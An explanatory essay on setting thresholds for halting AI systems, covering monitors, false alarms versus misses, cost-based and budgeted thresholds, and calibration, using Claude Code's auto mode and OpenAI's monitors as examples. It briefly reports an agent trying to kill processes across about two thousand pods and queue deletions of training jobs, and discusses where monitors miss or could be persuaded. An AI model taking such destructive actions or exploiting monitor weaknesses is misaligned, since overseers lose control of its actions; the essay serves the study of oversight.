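# How strict should the conditions for halting an AI system be?

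## What a halt rule is and the two ways it can be wrong

A halt rule is a rule for stopping an AI system before it does harm. Companies, testing institutes and other overseers apply such rules to agents (AI systems that act through software tools, often for hours and with little supervision), to training runs, and to finished models awaiting release. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to halt the system. A loose rule requires a lot of evidence, so it lets some harmful systems continue. A strict rule requires little, so it stops some systems that would have done useful work.

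Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, provides an example. During one long session inside the company, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check called auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this incident and two others. In all three, the agent either found a safer route or consulted the user before continuing.

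### The parts of a halt rule

Every halt rule has a signal, a threshold, a response and a condition for restarting. The signal is whatever the rule measures. In Claude Code's auto mode, it is a second AI model's verdict on whether the user has authorised what a proposed command would do. The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's commentary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could otherwise persuade it to approve a bad command.

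The threshold is the level at which the signal triggers a response. Auto mode has one threshold for each command and another for the session, set at three blocked commands in a row or twenty in total. When auto mode blocks a command, it tells the agent to look for a safer path. When the session threshold is crossed, it stops the agent and brings in a human, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

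The restart condition is what has to happen before work resumes. When a monitor pauses a session with one of OpenAI's Astra models, the user reads the findings, compares them with what they had asked for, and then lets the agent continue or leaves it stopped, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* Developers who use the same models through OpenAI's API have no general way to resume a stopped conversation, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, so a mistaken stop is worse for them.

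In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a checking model to produce a safety score s_t, the signal, at each step t of a model's output. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where s_t falls below a fixed threshold λ. Low scores mean danger, so raising λ makes the rule stricter. When the signal measures suspicion instead, lowering the threshold makes the rule stricter.

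A tripwire is a rule that overseers fix in advance, so that crossing the threshold triggers the response without a fresh debate. Auto mode's limit of three or twenty blocks is an example. OpenAI has something close to a tripwire for training runs. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company expects staff who receive a highest-priority alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

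An agent's task, a training run, a model and a planned release are very different things to stop, but the same reasoning covers them all, and "design" will do as a common word for whatever overseers submit to a halt rule. Designs meet halt rules in four main settings:

- In deployed systems, a monitor follows an agent in use and halts it or calls a human when something looks wrong, a practice that Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls real-time failure detection.
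- In anomaly detection, unfamiliarity is itself the alarm, as when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, stopped a group of evaluations in July 2026 after its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, an incident that OpenAI reported.
- Evaluations before use decide whether a model may run at all, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company withdrew a model from its own staff, built new tests out of the failures it had seen, and restored limited access after testing the improved safeguards.
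- Company thresholds name a level of dangerous ability at which a developer will add safeguards or stop, such as the "Critical" level for hacking ability that led the company to delay parts of a model's development and release in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

### False alarms and misses

A design is good if letting it proceed would turn out better than stopping it, and bad if it would turn out worse. A halt rule should stop bad designs and let good ones proceed. It can be wrong in two ways, by stopping a good design (a false alarm) or by letting a bad one proceed (a miss). According to Partnership on AI, a badly calibrated monitor either overwhelms the people in charge with false alarms or misses critical failures.

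Overseers see only the signal, so they have to investigate before they can sort a real case into one of these four boxes. A flag from OpenAI's monitor is a reason to check whether the agent acted against its instructions, not proof that it did. Timing also makes cases harder to sort. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the alarm comes, and OpenAI cautions that a stop does not undo it. Stopping a bad design an hour late still counts as a success, even if most of the damage is done.

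A halt rule's false-alarm rate is the share of good designs that it stops. Its detection rate is the share of bad designs that it stops, and its miss rate is the share that it lets through. The base rate is the share of bad designs among all those submitted, which depends on what people build and submit, not on the rule. Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error, a miss a type II error, and the detection rate the power of a test.

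A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and auto mode blocked 89%, but a rule that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds to it. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. If every false alarm ended the session and the errors were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 harmless actions would be halted by mistake. Anthropic avoids this by normally having the agent retry once after a false alarm and letting the session continue.

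### What moving the threshold does

Imagine a signal that gives each design a suspicion score. The scores of good designs scatter around 0 in a bell curve, those of bad designs scatter around 2.93, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. The rates then follow from the position of the line:

| Stop if the score is above | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
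|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 99.2% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 97.3% |
| 1.64 | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 82.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 66.5% |

Each step down the table saves some good designs and lets more bad ones through, but the ratio between the two changes. Moving the line from 0.5 to 1.0 saves 15 more good designs in every hundred and lets through about two more bad ones in every hundred. Moving it from 2.0 to 2.5 saves fewer than two more good ones and lets through nearly 16 more bad ones.

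The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has one point for each threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the rule stops nothing, to the top right corner, where it stops everything. If the signal is uninformative, the curve is a straight diagonal between those corners, because the rule stops good and bad designs at equal rates. The more informative the signal, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner, where a rule would stop every bad design and no good ones.

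Changing a halt rule's threshold trades missed failures against false alarms. To catch more failures without raising more false alarms, overseers need a better signal. Schirmer and colleagues compared signals by monitoring a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, as it worked on mathematics problems. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions when it used a separate model trained to check mathematical steps. It caught about half when it used the small model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation.

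Auto mode's two stages make a similar tradeoff in a working product. A fast first filter, designed to err on the side of blocking, stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then uses reasoning to review whatever the filter flagged. Together, the two stages have a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real incidents. Still, Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to cut false alarms by about 95%.

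A harsher test of auto mode used 253 actions, which another AI model judged good or bad with human checking. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 bad actions and 22 of the 111 good ones, a detection rate of 19% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. These rates put it almost exactly on the diagonal of the ROC plot, so the signal carried no useful information on those cases. The counts come from a second-hand summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The testers deliberately set authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so the result describes cases near the boundary and can't be generalised to ordinary use. It does show that an ROC curve depends on the set of cases as well as the signal.

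OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards for long-running agents "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned them to interrupt less "without weakening the safeguards", which is a common promise. Loosening the threshold on the same signal would weaken the safeguards unless the strict setting was stopping only good designs. If it was also stopping bad ones, a better signal is needed to interrupt less without letting more of them through.

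### Base rates and two different demands

If 100 of 1,000 designs are bad, a rule with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% stops 90 of the bad designs and 45 of the 900 good ones, so a third of the designs it stops are good.

If only 1% of the designs are bad, the same rule stops 9 of the 10 bad designs and about 50 of the 990 good ones, so roughly 85% of the stopped designs are good. The rule is 18 times as likely to stop a bad design as a good one (90% divided by 5%), so the odds of bad to good are 18 times higher among stopped designs than among all designs. Odds of 1 to 9 (10% bad) become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 (1% bad) become 2 to 11. With base rate b, false-alarm rate f and detection rate d, the share of stopped designs that are good is (1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bd].

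Low base rates of serious harm are realistic. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate across all sessions, including unflagged ones, is presumably lower.

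Someone who complains that a halt rule mostly stops good designs, and someone who replies that hardly anything bad gets past it, may both be right, since they hold the rule to different standards. One standard is that few stopped designs be good. This is the demand to stop only designs that are unlikely to be good. The other standard is that few passed designs be bad. Three of the thresholds from the earlier table fare very differently under the two:

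| Stop if the score is above | Stopped designs that are good (10% bad) | Passed designs that are bad (10% bad) | Stopped designs that are good (1% bad) | Passed designs that are bad (1% bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 59% | 0.4% | 94% | 0.03% |
| 1.64 | 33% | 1.2% | 85% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 8% | 3.6% | 48% | 0.3% |

A stricter rule makes the designs that pass safer, but it also stops more good ones. Either error is easy to avoid if the other doesn't matter, since overseers can keep out every bad design by stopping everything and avoid false alarms by stopping nothing. When bad designs are rare, a rule can also look better than it is if judged only by the designs it passes. If 1% of designs are bad, 99% of those passed will be good even if overseers never stop anything.

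When harm is rare, it is very hard to ensure that few of the stopped designs are good. If 1% of designs are bad and the rule must still catch 90% of them, keeping good designs to one in ten of those stopped requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. That is a fiftieth of the 5% in the example and would require a much better signal.

The demand to stop only designs that are unlikely to be good can also be applied to each design separately, which is stricter. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 1.64 and 10% of designs bad, a third of the stopped designs are good overall, but these stopped designs include some with extreme scores that are almost certainly bad. A design that only just crosses the threshold has about an 84% chance of being good. To stop a design only when it is more likely bad than good, overseers would have to raise the threshold to about 2.2. The rule would then stop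 12 good designs instead of 45, but let 24 bad ones through instead of 10. Whether 33 fewer false alarms are worth 14 more misses depends on the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false alarm.

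## Deriving the threshold from the costs of each error

Accepting 14 more misses to avoid 33 false alarms is worthwhile if the loss from a miss is less than about 2.4 times the loss from a false alarm. That comparison only ranks two thresholds, but a short derivation gives the best threshold for any pair of losses. It uses three quantities: the probability p that the design is bad given everything the overseers know, the loss F from a false alarm, and the loss M from a miss.

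### When halting costs less than proceeding

Suppose the overseers halt the design. With probability 1 − p it was good and they lose F. With probability p it was bad, so halting was right and they lose nothing. The expected loss from halting is therefore (1 − p)F. If they let the design proceed, they lose M with probability p, so the expected loss is pM. Halting is better when

pM > (1 − p)F.

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so the overseers should halt when

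p > F / (F + M).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the same threshold for any choice between two classes. The threshold depends only on the cost ratio M/F, so doubling both costs doesn't change it. If the two errors cost the same, the overseers should halt at a 50% chance that the design is bad. If a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, they should halt at 10%, and if it costs 99 times as much, they should halt at 1%.

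A 1% threshold means halting designs that are almost certainly good. Suppose each of 100 designs has a 2% chance of being bad, and letting a bad design proceed costs 99 times as much as halting a good one, which costs F. Halting them all stops about 98 good designs, at a cost of 98F. Letting them all proceed lets about two bad ones through, at a cost of 198F. Halting is therefore the better policy, even though about 98% of the halted designs would have done no harm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

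Anyone who wants to halt only designs that are more likely bad than good is setting a threshold of at least 50%. F/(F + M) is that high only if a false alarm (F) is at least as bad as a miss (M), which is hard to believe for most serious harms.

### Adding the base rate and the signal

Overseers don't observe p directly. They see a signal s, and they may have some idea of the base rate b. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in odds:

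p / (1 − p) = [b / (1 − b)] × LR(s).

LR(s) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often bad designs produce the signal s than good designs do. Since halting is better when p/(1 − p) exceeds F/M, the overseers should halt when

LR(s) > (F/M) × (1 − b)/b.

Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derives the rule in this form, with the base rate included. For the two bell curves of the earlier example, centred on 0 and 2.93, the likelihood ratio at score s is e^(2.93s − 4.29). Solving for s gives the best threshold for each cost ratio:

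| Cost ratio M/F | Halt if p exceeds | Best score threshold (10% bad) | False-alarm and detection rates | Best score threshold (1% bad) | False-alarm and detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.2 | 1.3%, 76% | 3.0 | 0.1%, 46% |
| 9 | 10% | 1.5 | 7%, 93% | 2.3 | 1.1%, 74% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.65 | 26%, 98.9% | 1.5 | 7%, 93% |
| 999 | 0.1% | −0.14 | 56%, 99.9% | 0.68 | 25%, 98.8% |

With 1,000 designs, 10% of them bad, and a cost ratio of 99, the threshold of 0.65 produces total losses of about 340F. Overseers who stopped only designs more likely to be bad than good would use a threshold of 2.2 and lose roughly 2,400F, almost all of it from misses.

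The threshold of 1.5 appears twice in the table, once for a cost ratio of 9 with 10% bad designs and once for a cost ratio of 99 with 1% bad designs. Costs and base rates enter the formula only as a product, which is why Ling and Sheng call them interchangeable. Two overseers can therefore disagree about how common bad designs are and how much harm they do, and still agree on the threshold.

A wrong base rate is as harmful as a wrong cost. Suppose a monitor learned from a test set in which half the actions were bad, and it gives an action a 50% chance of being bad. If only 1% of actions in real use are bad, the correct figure is 1%. Elkan proves a general formula for this correction, which holds if the good cases and the bad cases each look the same as they did in training. An overseer who skipped the correction and halted the system when the monitor reported a 10% chance would actually be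 halting it at about 0.1%.

### What goes into F and M

The cost of halting a good design, F, and the cost of missing a bad one, M, are both differences between stopping a design and letting it proceed. If every halt costs h in staff time and restarting, whether the design was good or bad, then h adds to F and subtracts from M, because a miss spares the overseers that expense. Elkan warns that people easily build contradictory cost tables by measuring entries from different baselines, and advises counting benefits instead, all measured from the situation before the decision.

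The loss from a false alarm, F, includes the work the system would have done, the delay, and the effort of restarting. A training run, for instance, may have to repeat the computation since its last saved state. Where the response is to stop and try again, as in Claude Code's auto mode, F is roughly the effort of another attempt. For a company-wide pause, F includes the lost work of everyone who has to wait.

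Some users switch a safeguard off after too many false alarms. The formula doesn't account for this well because it treats every false alarm as equally harmful. A user who tolerates five needless interruptions a day may disable the monitor at the sixth. The monitor then detects nothing, so the sixth alarm does as much harm as all the misses that follow. Near that point, F is much larger than an estimate based only on lost minutes, and the threshold should be more lenient.

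The cost of a miss, M, is the harm left after people undo what they can. If an agent deletes a folder, M is the time needed to restore it from a backup, or the value of its contents if there is no backup. Backups, spending limits and narrow permissions therefore reduce damage and also justify a looser threshold. In the table's 10% case, cutting the cost ratio from 99 to 9 reduces the best false-alarm rate from 26% to 7%, with no improvement in the signal.

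Costs can also vary from case to case under the same rule. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance plus the 2% it would have earned. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and approving one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. By the same reasoning, an agent's monitor should block a database deletion at a much lower level of suspicion than a web search.

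### Paying to find out

So far the overseers have had only two actions, but in practice they can often investigate first by asking the user, running another test or having someone read the log. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, analysed a third action of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. The machine could name a character or reject it as too ambiguous. Chow assumed that a misreading costs more than a rejection and that a rejection costs more than a correct reading. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints the paper, and statisticians still call the third action Chow's reject option. The name can be confusing in a discussion of halt rules, because "reject" here means declining to decide, not halting the system.

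Suppose an investigation costs r, whether the design is good or bad, and always reveals the truth. Investigating beats letting the design proceed when r < pM, which means that p exceeds r/M. It beats halting when r < (1 − p)F, which means that p is below 1 − r/F. The overseers should therefore

- let the design proceed if p is below r/M,
- investigate if p lies between r/M and 1 − r/F,
- halt if p is above 1 − r/F.

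The middle range exists only if r/M is smaller than 1 − r/F, which rearranges to r < FM/(F + M). Hu gives the same two thresholds and the same limit on the price. With a cost ratio of 99, they work out as follows:

| Price of investigating | Let proceed below | Halt without investigating above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1F | 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5F | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.9F | 0.9% | 10% |
| 0.99F or more | 1% | 1% |

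When investigating costs little, the best rule lets fewer designs pass without a check and halts far fewer outright. The cost of a miss, M, affects only the lower threshold, and the cost of a false alarm affects only the upper one. If investigating costs at most half as much as a false alarm, and a miss costs at least as much as a false alarm, the best rule never halts outright a design that is more likely good than bad, however large M is. Halting only designs that are unlikely to be good looked indefensible when misses are costly, but it becomes reasonable once overseers can investigate at low cost.

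This result depends on a perfect investigation. Suppose instead that the investigation clears every good design but also lets 10% of the bad ones go ahead. Its expected loss rises to r + 0.1pM. With r = 0.1F and M = 99F, the upper threshold falls from 90% to about 8%. As M grows, the expected loss from an unreliable investigation rises, and the rule gets closer to halting straight away. Overseers who rely on human reviewers to keep a strict rule tolerable therefore need to know how often those reviewers approve bad designs.

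The cost of an investigation may also differ between good and bad designs, and Hu's general formulas allow for this. If a suspect agent keeps running while someone reads its log, a bad design can do harm in the meantime. If the agent is paused during the check, a good design is delayed unnecessarily.

Sometimes the limit is how many cases a team can investigate, such as 50 logs a day, rather than what each investigation costs. Chow's 1957 paper gives a version of the rule for this case, which fixes the share of rejections and minimises errors. If both errors are equally bad, the machine should reject the cases in which its best guess is least likely to be right. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then showed that the error rate of such a system can be calculated from how often it rejects cases at each threshold, without labelling any of them. Each threshold is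 a limit on the chance of error, so the rejection rates show how those chances are distributed, and the error rate is their average.

All of this assumes the estimated probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate rejection threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact probabilities are never available in practice. Its method limits the share of rejections in each class and needs neither probabilities nor costs. For a halt rule, that would mean setting one limit on the share of good designs the overseers investigate and another on the share of bad ones.

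### Setting a false-alarm budget

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed an approach that doesn't require the costs of each error. The overseers choose the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, then find the rule with the highest detection rate within that limit. Neyman and Pearson's lemma, which *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) restates, shows that this rule is also a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so both approaches choose a point on the same ROC curve. With a limit of 5%, the threshold in the running example is 1.64 and the detection rate is 90%, whatever the base rate and the costs.

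A budget still implies a cost ratio. A score of 1.64 is about 1.7 times as common among bad designs as among good ones. If 10% of designs are bad, that threshold is the best one only if a miss costs about 5 times as much as a false alarm, and if 1% are bad, only if it costs about 58 times as much. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the usual budget of 0.05 is a longstanding convention. Overseers who borrow it without working out the implied ratio have based the weight they give to harm on a statistical convention.

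A false-alarm budget has advantages when costs are unknown or disputed. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that the cost-based method needs the costs as inputs and puts no explicit cap on either error. A budget also suits cases where the limit is how many false alarms people can handle, for example because reviewers have limited hours or users will turn a monitor off after too many interruptions. It is also useful when the base rate could change suddenly, such as when attackers find a new trick, because the false-alarm rate depends only on the scores of good designs.

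Capping the false-alarm rate puts no limit on misses. Overseers who fear misses more can instead cap the miss rate and minimise false alarms. In the running example, a 1% cap on misses puts the threshold at 0.60 and stops 27% of good designs. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) controls both errors by leaving some cases undecided, which brings back Chow's third action without assigning it a cost. If the overseers halt designs that score above 2.33 and let those below 0.60 proceed, they stop 1% of the good designs and pass 1% of the bad ones. The 26% of each group with scores in between go to investigation.

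The cost-based rule is better when overseers can estimate the costs and the base rate to within a factor of a few. When they can't, a budget is easier to agree on and to check. It should have a review date, because a fixed budget stays the same even when the harm from a miss grows.

### Re-pricing the threshold as stakes rise

In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) calls a system "mis-built" if its threshold can't be adjusted as the stakes change. Qian's model has a specialised agent that is good at some tasks and dangerous at a few others. For each task, a detector decides whether the agent acts or escalates by handing the task to someone else. Acting on a safe task earns g, acting on a fatal one loses L, and escalating costs e in either case. A false alarm therefore costs g + e and a miss costs L − e, so the detector should escalate when the chance that a task is fatal exceeds (g + e)/(g +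 L).

Qian concludes that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". As L rises, the same detector has to operate at a point on its ROC curve where it stops more safe tasks. In the table of cost ratios, when 10% of designs are bad, increasing the ratio from 9 to 999 raises the best false-alarm rate from 7% to 56%. A threshold that suited an agent editing text would be far too loose if the same agent gained control of a company's payments.

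Qian also shows when a stricter threshold no longer helps. If the detector receives only a simplified view of each task, some safe tasks may look exactly like some fatal ones. Whatever share of those safe tasks it lets through, it must let through the same share of the fatal ones, so no threshold can separate them. When the loss from a fatal task exceeds a critical value, the best policy is to escalate all of these indistinguishable tasks. If up to 1% of them may be fatal and escalating a task costs half of what a safe task earns, that critical value is 149 times those earnings.

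That critical loss is another form of the cost-based threshold. When the signal carries no information, every design has the same p, the base rate, so the overseers should halt all of them once F/(F + M) falls below the base rate, and none before then.

Qian proposes exempting the detector from the restriction that blinds the agent. A narrow agent may be unable to do many things, but its detector should still be able to detect every difference between a safe task and a fatal one. The result is a theorem about a simple model, and Qian has no measurements from a working system. The model also assumes that tasks arrive independently, so it doesn't cover clusters of fatal events.

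### If a miss counts as infinitely bad

As M grows, F/(F + M) shrinks towards zero. If M is infinite, as some people will say it should be because no amount of useful work could justify a catastrophe, the rule halts any design with any chance of being bad. Evidence almost never brings that chance to exactly zero. In the running example, a bad design can get even a very low score, so the rule would halt every design.

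Qian reaches the same result for a detector with a fixed miss rate. As the loss from a fatal task grows without limit, the expected loss from misses eventually exceeds any gain from acting. Escalating everything is always an option and always avoids ruin, so Qian asks whether any other policy can do better and still be safe. A policy can do so if it caps the loss, for example with a spending limit, or if it reduces the miss rate in proportion as the loss grows, so that a loss 1,000 times larger comes with a miss rate 1,000 times smaller.

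Such a reduction may be feasible. When a detector can gather independent pieces of evidence, each further piece cuts the miss rate by a similar factor, so three tenfold reductions require only about three times as much evidence as one. Proving that the miss rate is so low is harder. Qian calculates that the number of labelled fatal examples needed grows in proportion to the loss, and notes that a well-run system stops producing such examples.

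Some designs might also avoid halting every task. If some safe tasks give signals that no fatal task can give, the detector can let those tasks run however large L becomes. For example, a program that physically can't reach a network is safe from some kinds of failure. The value preserved under an extremely strict threshold is proportional to the share of safe tasks that give such signals.

With infinite costs, overseers also can't use the rule to identify the safer of two designs, because a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss has the same expected cost as a 50% chance. They can't use it to decide whether to halt a system either, if halting also carries some risk of catastrophe. Suppose a halted system would have found the software flaw that an attacker later uses to shut down a country's hospitals. If that loss is also infinite, halting the system and letting it run both have infinite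 expected cost. Pascal's wager, which argues for belief in God from an infinite reward, has the same defect, since a rival god might reward disbelief.

Irreversibility is a reason for precaution even when the possible loss is finite. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that someone who expects to learn more should be less willing to take a step that can't be undone, even if they have no special aversion to risk. Overseers can usually release a halted design later, but they can't always recall one after its release. If r is the cost of the delay, as in the investigate option, the design should proceed only if p is below r/M. If the delay costs a tenth as much as a false alarm and the cost ratio is 99, that threshold is about 0.1%, ten times stricter than the 1% that applies when overseers would learn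 nothing by waiting.

Repeated risks strengthen the case. If each release carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster through 100 releases is only 37%. If the disaster would also end all later work, M has to include the value of that work, which makes M very large, though still finite.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends a stronger form of precaution. It argues that choosing the option with the least bad worst case is reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The threatened outcomes must also be realistic, so a merely imaginable disaster isn't enough to stop a design. A new kind of AI model fits the condition about probabilities well, but it often doesn't fit the condition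 about gains, because a good design might do something that people badly need.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes that objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In most decisions every option carries some risk, so a principle that forbids any risky step also forbids the precaution itself. Applied to halt rules, the objection is that people set F too low. If a medical research system would save lives, the cost of a false alarm includes deaths, which are as irreversible as the deaths from a miss. If a system would protect against some other danger, halting it leaves that danger in place.

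In an invented example, a research system would save 1,000 lives a month for 20 years but has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. Letting it proceed would cause 10,000 deaths in expectation. Delaying it a month for a test that would reveal the danger would mean 1,000 fewer lives saved, so the overseers should wait. Halting it permanently would mean about 240,000 fewer, so they shouldn't do that. Advocates of precaution are therefore right about the delay in this case, but their critics are right about the permanent halt. If the test would reveal nothing, even the month's delay would be a mistake.

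The answer also depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that each year of delay in spreading through space loses an enormous number of potential future lives. But extinction would lose all of them, so he calculates that reducing its probability by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This calculation gives full weight to people who don't yet exist. If only people alive today count, M is at most the loss of their lives, and each year of delay loses those who die waiting, so the best threshold is much less strict.

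## Finding out what error rates a threshold will have

The thresholds calculated so far came from two known bell curves, one for good designs and one for bad. Overseers of a real monitor don't have those curves, so they have to estimate its error rates from a calibration set, a collection of labelled cases that they use to choose a threshold before the rule goes into use.

### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

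Suppose the overseers have suspicion scores for 100 good designs and will accept a false-alarm rate of 5%. They could set the threshold at the fifth-highest score and halt any design that scores above it, which would stop four of the 100. If the next good design comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking with the other 100. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in the top five, so the chance is 5/101, or just under 5%.

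Statisticians call this method conformal risk control, and Schirmer and colleagues apply it to language-model monitors. If a threshold λ would stop a share R(λ) of n good calibration cases, they choose the strictest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the false-alarm budget. The added 1/(n + 1) counts the next design as a false alarm in advance, which corrects for the small sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the theorem behind the method. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely.

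The theorem also requires an error that moves in only one direction as the rule gets stricter. False alarms only rise and misses only fall, so the theorem can cover either one alone, but the total harm from both usually falls and then rises. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that the guarantee can fail almost completely for errors that change direction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to these errors, with a guarantee that depends on how much adding or removing one case from the calibration set would change the risk.

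Conformal risk control keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over all the calibration sets the overseers might have collected, but not necessarily for the one they have. With 100 good cases and a 5% budget, about 44% of possible calibration sets would produce a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 5%.

A stricter version limits the chance of drawing such a set to δ. For each threshold, the overseers calculate an upper confidence bound U(λ, n, δ), which the true false-alarm rate exceeds with probability at most δ. They then choose the strictest λ for which U(λ, n, δ) ≤ ε. With 100 good cases, a 5% budget and 95% confidence, the threshold moves from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest. In the running example with the two bell curves, this typically lowers the detection rate from 90% to about 81%.

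### The smallest usable calibration set

The most cautious threshold that a calibration set can supply is its highest score. That threshold breaks a budget of α only if all n good cases happened to score below the level that a share α of good designs exceed. Each case does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent cases the chance is (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

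Both Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, and Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, use this minimum. The average-case method needs only 1/(n + 1) ≤ α:

| False-alarm budget | Good cases needed for an average guarantee | Good cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer cases than the minimum, the only threshold that meets the guarantee is an infinite one, which never halts anything. Even with the minimum, the rule may not be useful, because a threshold set at the highest good score may also be above most of the bad designs' scores. More cases allow a less extreme threshold. With a 5% limit on false halts and 95% confidence, the overseers need 93 good cases before they can let one of them cross the threshold.

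### How repeated checks add up

A monitor that checks an agent at every step has many chances to make a mistake. If each check of a good agent has probability p of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Checks in a run | Runs with a false alarm, at 5% per check | Rate per check that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
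| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.05% |

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses a monitor that checks every token (a word or piece of a word). The texts average about 120 tokens, so limiting false alarms to 1% of texts requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per token.

Checks on the same agent are rarely independent. An agent with an unusual but harmless style may look suspicious at every step, while an ordinary one never does. If each of n checks has a false alarm rate of p, then without independence the rate for a whole run can be anywhere between p and np, and no amount of data on single checks can determine it.

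Overseers can solve this by calibrating on whole runs. They record the most suspicious score in each good run and set the threshold from those maximums. The guarantee then covers the whole run, no matter how its steps depend on one another. But it assumes that future runs will be about as long. A threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate over ten independent checks gives about 14% over thirty. Calibrating this way also uses up data quickly, because a run with 200 steps supplies only one calibration case.

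### Results on language models

Schirmer and colleagues calibrated monitors in this way for mathematics problems and harmful conversations. On the mathematics problems, they monitored Mistral-7B-Instruct, which solved 26%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90%. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the final answers by comparing them with the known solutions. The harmful conversations came from two datasets, one in which people spent several turns trying to make a model misbehave, and another, FineHarm, which contains single exchanges.

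Both versions of risk control kept false alarms within their guarantees on all of these tasks. The average-case version caught more bad runs than the high-confidence version, which its looser guarantee allows. On mathematics, both raised the alarm about halfway through the wrong solutions they caught.

The detection rate depended on the signal, and calibration did not guarantee it. On FineHarm, the researchers used a checker trained to spot harm token by token, and the monitors caught nearly every harmful output. On the longer conversations, they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and the detection rate stayed below 80%.

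### Why a good ranking can make a bad alarm

Researchers usually summarise a signal by the area under its ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen bad design scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for an uninformative signal, 1 for a perfect one and 0.98 for the two bell curves. AUROC averages over every threshold, but a halt rule uses only one, usually one with a low false-alarm rate.

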